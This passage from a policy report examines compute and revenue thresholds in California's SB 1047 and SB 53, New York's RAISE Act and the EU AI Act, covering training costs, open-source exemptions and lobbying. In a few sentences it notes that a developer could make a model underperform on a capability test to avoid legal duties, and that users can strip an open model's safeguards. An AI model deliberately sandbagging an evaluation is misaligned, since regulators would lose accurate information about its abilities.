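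In the same letter, the associations called the compute test a "flawed proxy" for catastrophic risk because it ignores what a model can do, and said the test would soon be obsolete. They also warned Wiener not to bring back the cost test from SB 1047. Chamber of Progress objected to an "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold" that was not in the July bill, probably carrying the objection over from the previous year.

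By September, the three associations had mostly shifted their attention to the revenue test. In the letter the committee reproduced, they mentioned the 10^26 threshold but did not ask legislators to change it. They complained that a small company could build a dangerous model and escape the main duties, and to support this they quoted the working group's warning about developer-level thresholds.

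The group's fear that a size test would catch large companies that were only exploring AI hardly applied to SB 53, because the law would cover such a company only if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The rest of the warning was fair, since a developer like DeepSeek might build a very capable model while staying below the law's compute or revenue thresholds.

Still, the complaint was odd, because the same associations had warned in 2024 about the burden on smaller companies. They wanted a test of risk or capability instead, and suggested in July that the bill could anticipate national or international benchmarks. Google had made a similar proposal in Brussels in 2023. The difficulty was the same, since the working group had just found no agreement on which evaluations to trust. None of the associations proposed a different number of operations.

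### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. The New York bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, plus some cheaper models distilled from them. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. According to the committee, developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident and could have faced fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

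Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the spending test with SB 53's $500 million revenue test. Maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and added an office to oversee developers, so its law remains somewhat stricter than California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

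OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the New York law, while repeating that they wanted federal rules. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz had attacked the bill when it passed the legislature, arguing that state laws would hold the United States back against its rivals.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also combines a compute test with a revenue test. Large developers had complained for years about a patchwork of state laws. A shared design removes part of that problem because a company can use the same calculation to find out whether each state's law covers it, even if the deadlines and fines differ.

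### The campaign for a federal override

The companies also responded to the patchwork of state rules by asking the federal government to stop states from regulating frontier models at all. In 2025, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all called for federal law to take precedence over state law. That May, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the ban, arguing that it would leave the country with neither state rules nor a national policy.

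The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. A week later Wiener added the frontier duties to SB 53. California probably could not have enforced them if the ban had become law.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the order's effect depends on the courts and Congress. By early October 2026, Congress had not passed an override.

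The July 2025 text of SB 53 already included a clause under which the act would not apply where federal law preempted it. Anthropic also preferred federal rules, but it supported SB 53 because "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It disagreed with the other companies largely about what should happen until a federal law passed. Such a law could apply the 10^26 threshold nationally, or block the state laws without replacing them with any duties on developers.

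## Does training compute pick out the risky models, and does it spare small companies?

Opponents of compute thresholds in Brussels and Sacramento argued that training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and that a threshold would catch start-ups. How well each claim holds up depends on the year and on whether the threshold is the EU's 10^25 FLOP or California's 10^26.

### Compute as a first filter

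Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds in detail in 2024. They argued that training with more compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts its data, and that models with lower loss tend to be more capable. They considered more capable models riskier because people can misuse them in more harmful ways and will rely on them more heavily.

Scaling laws describe the well-established link between compute and loss. Loss predicts what a model can do less reliably. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and a new ability can seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Capability is an uncertain guide to risk, which also depends heavily on how many people want to misuse AI, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with an attack.

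Heim and Koessler thought compute was still good enough for a first filter. They argued that the cruder a measure is, the less costly and less final the duties it triggers should be. American environmental officials similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before doing a full risk assessment.

They also considered compute hard to game. A developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. But a developer that wants to stay below a benchmark limit might lower its model's score on that test without making the model much less useful.

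### Hooker's critique

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker concluded that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker had an interest in the issue because she headed the research lab Cohere For AI (see the lab's policy summary, *The Limits of Thresholds*), and the lab's parent company, Cohere, develops language models.

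Hooker noted that small models often beat large ones. Aya 23 8B, from her own lab, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, more and more models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. She attributed this to cleaner data and better training methods.

These examples compare numbers of parameters, which are only one of the two factors in the compute formula. None of the models she compares is on the list of models above 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, compiled in mid-2025. Her examples therefore show that size is a poor guide to ability among models below the EU threshold, but not that such models could match the best ones.

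In reply, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* accepted that small models sometimes beat larger ones. But it pointed out that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in those models first.

Hooker's objection to the specific numbers is harder to answer. She found no justification for 10^25 or 10^26 in any of the policies that used them, and researchers had often failed to predict which abilities appear at which scale. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised personal data, do increase with scale, but models far below either threshold already produced them.

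Heim and Koessler thought her essay lacked nuance about the purpose of thresholds, but they agreed that the right number was highly uncertain. They wanted regulators to update it but could not say whether it should go up or down. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, because they produce a more capable model from the same amount of compute. Cheaper computing and evidence that the covered models are harmless are reasons to raise it.

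### Evidence since 2024

Epoch AI's work on its list provides a rough test of how closely compute and capability are related. Many developers do not publish enough information to calculate their models' training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores. It checked this method on models whose compute it knew, leaving out each model or model family in turn and estimating its compute from the scores.

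Estimates of training compute based on models' scores were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Training compute varies by factors of thousands, so the scores do track it, but too loosely to sort models near a threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model trained with 4.6 times as much compute. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, above the threshold. The test covered only a handful of models, all about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 or better, so the errors would probably have been larger if it had included older models.

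Among the largest models, the link between compute and capability weakened further in 2025. In 2024 it was fair to say that the most compute produced the best model, but a year later there was at least one prominent exception, xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI still lists it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in a summary that links to data from July 2026. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and reports a suspicion that it lacked their algorithmic improvements.

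Distillation also weakens the link between a model's training compute and its capability. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model that helped to teach it. At $2 a chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, $6 million buys about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. The example is less clear-cut because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, so the two models share much of their training.

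Casper and colleagues also report that the Commission's draft guidelines counted the training of a teacher model towards the total. The final guidelines let providers leave it out, which makes distillation a legal way to stay below 10^25.

Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it do more computation for each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as one trained above it. The gains often flatten out until researchers find new ways to use the extra computation, but the paper reproduces a chart in which gains continued over a 10,000-fold increase in computation.

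This run-time computation would be hard to add to the legal total because it depends on how each customer uses the model. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models to reason, is easier to include, and both the EU and California count it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists distillation, run-time computation and cheap fine-tuning among the main ways around a threshold.

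### Missed models and false alarms

A threshold can miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one. Nobody can count these errors exactly, because there is no agreed list of dangerous models, but Epoch AI's list gives an idea of where errors are likely.

The 10^25 threshold is most likely to miss small reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below it because of their size. The threshold probably also misses Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. All five models were capable for their time, though that does not mean they could have caused a catastrophe.

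The 10^26 threshold missed most of the leading models of mid-2025. Epoch AI put 33 models at 10^25 or more but estimated that only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceeded 10^26, and it called the Opus 4 figure speculative. It put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 and gave no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Senator Wiener had deliberately excluded the models of 2024, so the high threshold was a mistake only if later models below it were dangerous.

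False positives are easier to find at the EU's lower threshold. GPT-4 is on the list at 2.1 × 10^25, and the California Assembly's privacy committee thought it probably could not cause a critical harm. The list also includes Saudi oil company Aramco's Metabrain AI, at 1.1 × 10^25, and the video generators Sora and Veo. Not all of these are errors under the AI Act, because it defines systemic risk by a model's reach as well as its most dangerous abilities.

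The EU can correct the threshold's errors in both directions. Providers can contest the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* adds that distilling a model to stay below 10^25 FLOP may not avoid this classification, since the Act also allows officials to classify models by "indicators and benchmarks". SB 53 has no procedure for designating models below its 10^26 threshold, so it would not cover a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

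### Capability tests as the alternative

Google told EU negotiators in 2023 that performance tests would be better than a compute threshold. Its doubts about compute were reasonable then and are better founded now, because small models, distillation and run-time reasoning have made training compute less informative. But by October 2026 neither the EU nor California had made a capability test the automatic trigger for developers' duties.

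According to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published six reports that raise important considerations about how the AI Act regulates general-purpose models.

Even good tests of a model's capabilities could not easily replace compute as the first filter, because they come too late to trigger security measures before training begins. A developer could also make its model underperform on a test that decides whether the developer has legal duties.

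Tests are more useful as a second step, after a compute threshold determines who must run them, as in the AI Act. Critics were right that compute is a poor measure of danger, but in 2023 and 2024 they had no alternative that a legislature could have enacted, and there was still no ready-made one two years later.

### What a training run costs

The claim about start-ups depends first on what it costs to reach a threshold. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour:

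4 × 10^14 × 3,600 seconds = 1.44 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour

10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $139 million

A company would need about 30,000 chips for a little over three months to train a model with 10^26 operations. A run of 10^25 operations takes a tenth as long on the same chips and costs about $14 million.

Heim and Koessler estimate that training a model costs $70 million at 10^26 operations and $7 million at 10^25. Their estimate for 10^26 is half the $139 million estimate, mainly because they assume each chip does more work. At their price of $1.80 per chip-hour, their figures imply that each chip performs about 7 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If training at 10^26 operations cost $139 million instead of $70 million, any new model above that threshold would also have met SB 1047's $100 million cost condition.

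In a March 2026 Epoch AI article, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu found that final training runs account for less than half of what developers spend on computing for research and development. They drew on evidence from the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A company that spends $14 million on a final run has therefore probably spent much more than that on computing in total.

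Andreessen Horowitz claimed in August 2024 that early-stage start-ups routinely spent over $100 million on training, which was implausible even then. Among models released by that date, the largest for which Epoch AI gives an estimate was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. It took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $69 million at the prices above. The first model known to have passed 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3 in February 2025, and its developer, xAI, had raised billions of dollars by then.

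### How falling prices change the thresholds

Heim and Koessler cite research showing that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If that continues, the cost of reaching a fixed threshold falls quickly, while a $100 million condition keeps out anyone who spends less. The table starts from the $2 calculation:

| Price of computation | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Compute at which SB 1047 would have covered a new model |
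|---|---|---|---|
| Starting price | $14 million | $139 million | 10^26 |
| Half, after about 2 years | $7 million | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| A quarter, after about 4 years | $3.5 million | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| An eighth, after about 6 years | $1.7 million | $17 million | 5.8 × 10^26 |

On these assumptions, SB 1047's cost condition would have begun to exempt some models above 10^26 after about a year. From then on, the bill would have protected small companies better than a pure compute test, but it would have covered fewer of those models.

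The EU has the opposite problem because its threshold has no cost condition. A 10^25 FLOP training run was a major investment in 2023, but many small companies could afford one by the end of the decade. Opponents were therefore right that a fixed threshold would reach ever smaller companies in the EU, but SB 1047's $100 million condition would have prevented this for new models unless the legislature lowered it. SB 53's revenue test keeps protecting small companies however cheap computing becomes.

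### How many models and developers are above each threshold

Article 52 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. No such list seems to be public yet, so the available counts come from researchers:

| Source | At or above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, mid-2025 count | 33 models from 12 developers | 2 models from 2 developers |
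| Epoch AI, projection for the start of 2027 | Not given | About 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, forecast for the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI, projection for 2030 | Not given | 235 (scenarios from 61 to 528) |

The Epoch AI count is uncertain. The researchers described only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and ten as speculative. They also found 22 models that they believed were below 10^25 but could not confidently rule out. At least one more model, Grok 4, has since exceeded 10^26, and the real number by late 2026 was probably much higher.

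*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected how much computation the world would spend on AI and how developers would divide it among large and small models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from the investment in the largest training run and the number of models close to it. Although their methods differ, both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database, so their agreement that the number of models above the thresholds will rise steeply is weaker evidence than if they had used independent data.

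The counts also do not measure how many models the law covers. Kumar and Manning point out that some models are available only in China, and a company that modifies someone else's model may become a provider too. But a forecast of over a hundred models above 10^25 by 2028 suggests that the EU's upper tier will not stay limited to a few leading developers.

Kumar and Manning also looked at a moving threshold, similar to one Hooker had recommended, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a stable 14 to 16 new models a year. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

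A threshold that rose with the largest training runs would keep regulators' workload steady and exempt developers who had fallen behind. But a developer could not be sure of its duties in advance, because a competitor's training run might move the threshold. It would also exempt models that were still dangerous, since a model does not become safer when someone else trains a larger one.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

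The 12 developers that Epoch AI lists as having trained models with at least 10^25 FLOP include Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, but also several young companies funded by venture capital, such as Mistral and the American start-up Inflection.

Mistral 7B and the company's other 2023 models were far below the threshold. Mistral Large, released in February 2024, took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, which is 10% above the threshold. Epoch AI based this estimate on the cost of training and a cloud company's prices, and considers it imprecise, so the true total may well be below the threshold.

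The evidence that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, exceeds the threshold is stronger. Its training compute is estimated at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That estimate is also imprecise, but it would have to be about twice the true figure for the model to fall below the threshold. The list dates from mid-2025 and does not cover Mistral's later models.

By these estimates, Gemini 1.0 Ultra almost certainly met the EU threshold, and Mistral Large may have. Corporate Europe Observatory, a critic of the lobbying, was therefore almost certainly wrong when it wrote in March 2024 that only GPT-4 did.

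Mistral was therefore right to expect that a tier for the most capable models would affect it, but it had more money than the argument about struggling start-ups implied. At the prices above, 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $15 million, roughly 3% of what Mistral had raised by the end of 2023.

There is no sign that Aleph Alpha ever reached 10^25. None of its models is on the list, although Epoch AI examined smaller developers only briefly. When Andrulis gave evidence to the German parliament in May 2023, a 10^25 run would have cost about half of the €28 million the company had raised. By January 2024 it had raised more than $500 million and could easily have paid for one. As far as is known, the threshold placed no extra duties on the company for the models it had.

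### What compliance costs

The companies gave few figures when they argued about the cost of compliance. Andrulis and Anthropic disagreed about the burden, but neither gave an amount. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, gave a figure of over €300,000, but it was for AI-enabled products, not for testing a general-purpose model. DIGITALEUROPE wanted lighter rules and Anthropic had already paid for its own protocol, which gave each a reason for its view of the cost.

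As a hypothetical example, if a developer needed ten specialists at $300,000 a year each to comply, compliance would cost $3 million a year. That is 2% of the price of a training run of 10^26 operations, but more than a fifth of the price of a run of 10^25. Once computation costs a quarter as much, the same team would cost almost as much as the smaller run.

Under SB 1047, the team would have cost at most 3% of what a developer spent on computing for a new covered model, because that computing had to cost over $100 million. Under SB 53, it costs at most 0.6% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. The AI Act has no such limit, so Mistral and Aleph Alpha's 2023 argument about cost becomes stronger as computing gets cheaper, unless the Commission raises the threshold or accepts simpler compliance from small providers.

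## Open-source exemptions in Brussels and Sacramento

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and change it. The developer cannot take the copies back, see what people do with them, or stop someone from training away the safeguards. A company that keeps its parameters private and sells access over the internet can watch for misuse, block customers and switch the model off.

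A company that publishes its model's parameters has more difficulty meeting legal duties to monitor the model, shut it down or answer for its misuse. This helps explain why Meta and Aleph Alpha sought lighter rules for open models in Brussels, and why Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator attacked SB 1047's effect on open release in Sacramento. The EU included an exemption for open models in the AI Act. California adopted no such exemption, but Senator Wiener limited some of SB 1047's duties to copies under the developer's control.

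### The arguments over open release

In July 2023, GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, asked for changes to the AI Act in a joint paper with Hugging Face, EleutherAI and three other organisations. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* argues that open development lets outsiders study AI and helps small companies compete.

There is good evidence that open models help research. Lensa, an app that turns photographs into illustrations, produced sexualised images of women. Because it used an open image model, Stable Diffusion, a reporter was able to find images in the training data that encouraged this. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released 16 language models trained on the same data in the same order, with 154 intermediate versions of each, which researchers could use to study how models memorise text or pick up bias.

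But both examples depended on more than published parameters. The reporter needed the training data, and EleutherAI had documented its data and released its training code. Meta publishes Llama's parameters but not its training data, so outsiders can test the model and examine its internal workings but cannot search the data for the source of a fault.

Companies benefit from open models in other ways. A start-up can adapt an open model for a fraction of the cost of training one. The company that released it gets free improvements and tools from outside developers, and sites such as Hugging Face get more models to host. None of these benefits requires the company to publish its data or test results. The coalition also cited an estimate that open source adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy, but that figure is for open-source software in general, not AI models.

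GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the Act might treat open-source projects like commercial products. This was a reasonable worry for a project like BigScience, in which more than 1,200 researchers worked on the language model BLOOM using a French public supercomputer. The coalition accepted that openness alone could not guarantee good outcomes and asked for proportionate duties that took account of how people develop open models.

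Mistral went further. Arthur Mensch held that whoever builds an application should make it safe. Under that approach, the law would require little of a company that only publishes a model.

Critics, including Google, pointed out that users can remove an open model's safeguards. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December accepted the point and listed a model's release strategy and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk.

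Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, which matters most when the model could do serious damage without them. This is a reason to exempt weaker open models but not the most capable ones, and the negotiators did roughly that.

### How the EU exemption became narrower

On 28 November 2023 the Spanish presidency asked member states whether they could accept an exemption from the Act for open-source models without systemic risk. The draft articles in the same Council of the European Union note did not yet contain such an exemption.

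The open-source exemption could have left almost every open model entirely outside the Act. The draft compute threshold was still 10^26 FLOP, which no known model exceeded. A model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU would also have been presumed to pose systemic risk, but people who download a model do not necessarily register with anyone.

The 6 December draft offered two alternatives. The first, Article 2(x), would have exempted open models from the Act except for the upper-tier duties, the summary of training content and possibly the copyright policy. The drafters had put the copyright policy in brackets, which suggests they had not settled on it.

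The second alternative, Article C(4), would have exempted open models from the general duties on model providers "with the exception of paragraph 1(e)". But paragraph 1 no longer had a point (e). In the November draft, point (e) was the training summary, which became point (d) when the drafters moved model evaluation to the upper tier. They probably forgot to update the reference. Read literally, Article C(4) would have exempted open models from the training summary too.

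The final rule, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, is much narrower:

| Version | What open models below the upper tier could skip | What providers still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Presidency's question, 28 November | All requirements of the Act | Nothing |
| Article 2(x), 6 December | Nearly all requirements of the Act | Training summary; perhaps a copyright policy |
| Article C(4), 6 December | The general duties on model providers | Probably the training summary |
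| Final Article 53 | Technical documentation for authorities; information for companies building on the model | Copyright policy, training summary and cooperation with authorities |

The Act also exempts non-EU providers of qualifying open models from having to appoint a representative in the EU. None of these exemptions applies to models with systemic risk. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warned developers that the exemptions "are not blank cheques".

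The open-source exemption made the 10^25 FLOP threshold more important for open models than for closed ones. A company that publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP normally needs only a copyright policy and a training summary. At 1.1 × 10^25, it also has to write the documentation and meet all the upper-tier duties. A closed developer has to write the documentation even below the threshold, so crossing it adds only the upper-tier duties. The Commission can also end an open model's exemption below 10^25 by designating the model as a systemic risk.

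The exemption saves less work than it seems to. To qualify, a developer must publish information about the model's architecture and how to use it, including its capabilities and limitations. Companies building on the model would need much of this information anyway. The exemption mainly spares the developer from documenting its training process, testing and evaluation results for the authorities. This does not help outside researchers, who would learn more if the developer published those results.

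### Which licences qualify

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a licence as free and open-source only if it lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. They exclude licences that limit a model to research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require companies to obtain a separate licence once they pass a certain number of users.

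Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model to ask Meta for permission to use it. Very few companies are that large, but the clause means that Llama does not meet the Commission's definition of open source, even though Meta may describe it that way.

Only some of Mistral's models would meet the licence condition. Mistral 7B has an Apache licence, which allows commercial use and redistribution, while Mistral Large 2 came with a licence limited to research and non-commercial use. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 was also trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

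The Commission's final guidelines, as summarised by Orrick, allow open-source licences to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective criteria. This matters for models such as BLOOM, whose licence prohibits certain harmful uses, because developers would otherwise have had to give up either the restrictions or the exemption.

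A developer also loses the exemption if it makes money from access to the model. The Commission says this includes charging businesses for a model that academics can use free, or offering the model only on the developer's own website, which carries paid advertising. The developer keeps the exemption if it sells optional support or a premium version alongside the free model.

Under the guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository for the first time also places it on the EU market, and the provider is the developer who uploads it, not the repository. This protects Hugging Face and GitHub as hosts, but falls short of what they had requested for the developers who use their sites. In a collaboration, the provider is usually the coordinator, so most volunteers on a project like BigScience would have no duties.

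### SB 1047's shutdown duty

SB 1047 had no open-source exemption. As introduced in February 2024, the bill required developers to be able to fully shut down a covered model, and the California Legislature later added a definition of "full shutdown". Opponents called this requirement a "kill switch" and feared it would apply to downloaded copies.

Fei-Fei Li argued in her August *Fortune* article that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if someone else could switch it off. Jaikumar Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz compared the required shutdown capability to a backdoor in encryption, which hackers could exploit as easily as regulators could. He also claimed that developers would have to build this capability into every model because they could not know before training whether a model would be covered.

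His last claim was weak, since developers plan their computing budgets in advance. The comparison with a backdoor made sense only if the duty covered other people's computers, which the final text ruled out. A developer could comply by shutting down its own machines, without building a hidden switch into the model's parameters.

The California Legislature's final text counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a developer did not have to report incidents affecting downloaded copies it did not control.

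Ramaswamy also warned that start-ups could suddenly lose a model if the attorney general had it shut down. This was a real risk for companies renting access to a closed model, but those that had downloaded an open model could have kept running their own copies.

### Responsibility for modified copies

Other duties in SB 1047 extended to copies outside the developer's control. The duty to build in safeguards and the ban on releasing a dangerous model both covered derivatives. Developers had to explain in their safety protocols how they tested for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

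An open-weight developer would therefore have had to consider, before publishing a model and losing the ability to prevent misuse, what strangers might do with it once they had removed its safeguards. A closed developer could rely on safeguards it controlled, so the bill might have allowed closed access to a model that was too dangerous to publish.

Ramaswamy complained that the bill favoured closed models. He was right about the most dangerous models, but the disadvantage to open ones reflected their greater risk. Openness should have mattered less for models that remained safe after modification, although testing every plausible modification would still have been a burden.

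The August amendments required only reasonable care, which partly answered Meta's objection that developers would be liable for things they could not prevent. The final text also excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But nobody knew what reasonable care meant for an open release, and developers could not protect themselves through their licences, because the bill voided any contract term that shifted their liability to users in return for access to the model.

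Wiener had told Andreessen Horowitz that he had written and amended the bill to protect open source. Ramaswamy replied that it contained no such protections. He found only one benefit, a possible tax credit that would have needed another law, and he feared that a planned advisory committee on open source would add to the burden. The final text did more for open-source developers. It limited shutdowns, set a $10 million condition for fine-tuning, and gave them one of nine seats on the Board of Frontier Models, but it did not exempt them from testing or from the ban on dangerous releases.

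### Llama 3.1 405B under both laws

Another company could download Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and fine-tune it with 1% of that compute for about $500,000, at $2 per chip-hour.

Llama was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, so EU law presumes that it poses systemic risk and gives Meta no exemption for publishing it. Because Meta released it before August 2025, the company has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Meta could argue that Llama no longer matches the most advanced models. The Commission compares a model with the best ones at the time of notification, so Meta might have a good case for a 2024 model. But it could not avoid the systemic-risk classification by pointing to Llama's safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none.

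Even if Meta succeeded, it would still have to document the model, because the 700-million-user clause disqualifies its licence from the open-source exemption.

The other company has no duties as a model provider because it used far less than a third of Llama's original training compute (about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP). If Meta had not disclosed its compute and the company could not estimate it, the limit would have been a third of the EU threshold (3.3 × 10^24 FLOP). Meta's disclosure therefore lets other companies make much larger changes to the model before they take on provider duties.

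Under SB 1047, neither company would have had any duties for Llama, because its training compute was well below 10^26 operations and the fine-tuning rules applied only to models that were already covered.

The two laws also divide responsibility differently for larger models. Suppose Meta published a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of about $280 million:

| Another company's fine-tuning | Approximate cost | EU AI Act | SB 1047, final text |
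|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^24 FLOP | $3 million | No provider duties for the company | No duties for the company; unclear whether Meta is responsible for the copy |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $28 million | No provider duties for the company | Meta must take reasonable care over the risks of the copy |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP | $56 million | No provider duties for the company | The company becomes the developer of a new covered model |

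In the EU, the company modifying Meta's model would become a provider only if the modification used more than about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the original compute. It would then have to meet the systemic-risk duties itself. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risks. This implies that Meta should consider the likely effects of smaller modifications, although it cannot see who is making them.

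SB 1047 would have shifted responsibility sooner to a company that fine-tuned Meta's model, but an apparent drafting error in the bill's $10 million condition left it unclear who would be responsible for cheaply fine-tuned copies. Meta would still have had to consider cheap fine-tuning when it tested the original model.

### Open models under SB 53

SB 53 has no open-source exemption either, but it removes most of the reasons for wanting one because it imposes no shutdown duty, no ban on releasing dangerous models and no duty of care over modified copies. Meta would have the same duties for the hypothetical 2 × 10^26 model whether it published the parameters or kept them private.

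The company that fine-tuned the model would not become a frontier developer in any of the three cases in the table, because SB 53 counts the compute a developer has used itself. A non-profit collaboration could train a model with more than 10^26 operations and still avoid the main duties if its revenue stayed below $500 million.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments whether or not they publish their models' parameters, so outside researchers gain some information about closed models too. The EU's exemption has nearly the opposite effect for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, because a developer that publishes its parameters no longer has to document its evaluation results.

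## Money, access and accusations of capture

Companies, investors, safety groups and lobbying watchdogs accused one another of regulatory capture, which means shaping a rule to serve a private interest instead of the public interest. Legislators need to hear from the people they regulate, so lobbying alone is not capture. A convincing case would show that a lobbyist had unusual access to the officials making a decision, that those officials then moved towards the lobbyist's position, and that the final rule served the lobbyist's interest. Even this would not prove capture, because officials sometimes agree with a lobbyist for their own reasons.

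### Meetings and budgets in Brussels

Corporate Europe Observatory, which both campaigns and does research, counted who met EU officials and legislators about AI in 2023. It argues that legislators should keep Big Tech at a distance, as they do with tobacco companies, but its counts come from official disclosures that others can check. The table compares them with a count, cited by Bareis in his Verfassungsblog article, for two earlier EU laws on online platforms. In the 2023 counts, "industry" includes trade associations.

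| Meetings | Total | With industry | With civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Commission officials on AI, 2023 | 97 | 84 (87%) | 12 |
| Members of the Parliament on AI, 2023 | 277 | 185 (67%) | About one in ten |
| Commission on the Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act | 271 | 192 (71%) | Not given |

Google had ten meetings with commissioners and their staff, while all civil-society groups combined had twelve. In the Parliament, industry's share of meetings had risen from its 2019–2022 level of 56%.

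Corporate Europe Observatory based its Parliament figures on Parltrack's record of all 12,924 meetings that members had declared in 2023 by 12 October. It selected the meetings whose descriptions mentioned AI and classified the lobbyists using public information. The resulting count omits undeclared meetings and AI meetings described in other terms, and the data end a month before the talks on foundation models broke down. Neither count covers national ministries, where Mistral and Aleph Alpha did much of their lobbying. Both also combine all industry lobbying into a single group, although Microsoft and Mistral wanted different things.

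The 87% figure for Commission meetings is uncertain. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory put the corporate share of these meetings in 2023 at 78%. Meetings late in the year could explain the difference only if there were at least 11 more and none was with industry. It seems more likely that the group classified some meetings differently.

The meeting counts measure lobbyists' access, but not whether that access influenced the legislation. The best test is March 2023, when the Parliament's lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk by default. Members declared 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. The Parliament then replaced the proposal with separate duties for foundation models.

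Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the lobbying appears to have succeeded. Lobbying may have helped, but conservative members such as Axel Voss had their own objection to the proposal, which they said would class many harmless activities as high-risk. The companies also disliked the replacement, which was still binding and covered every foundation model. More than four-fifths of the year's declared meetings took place before the Parliament adopted the replacement.

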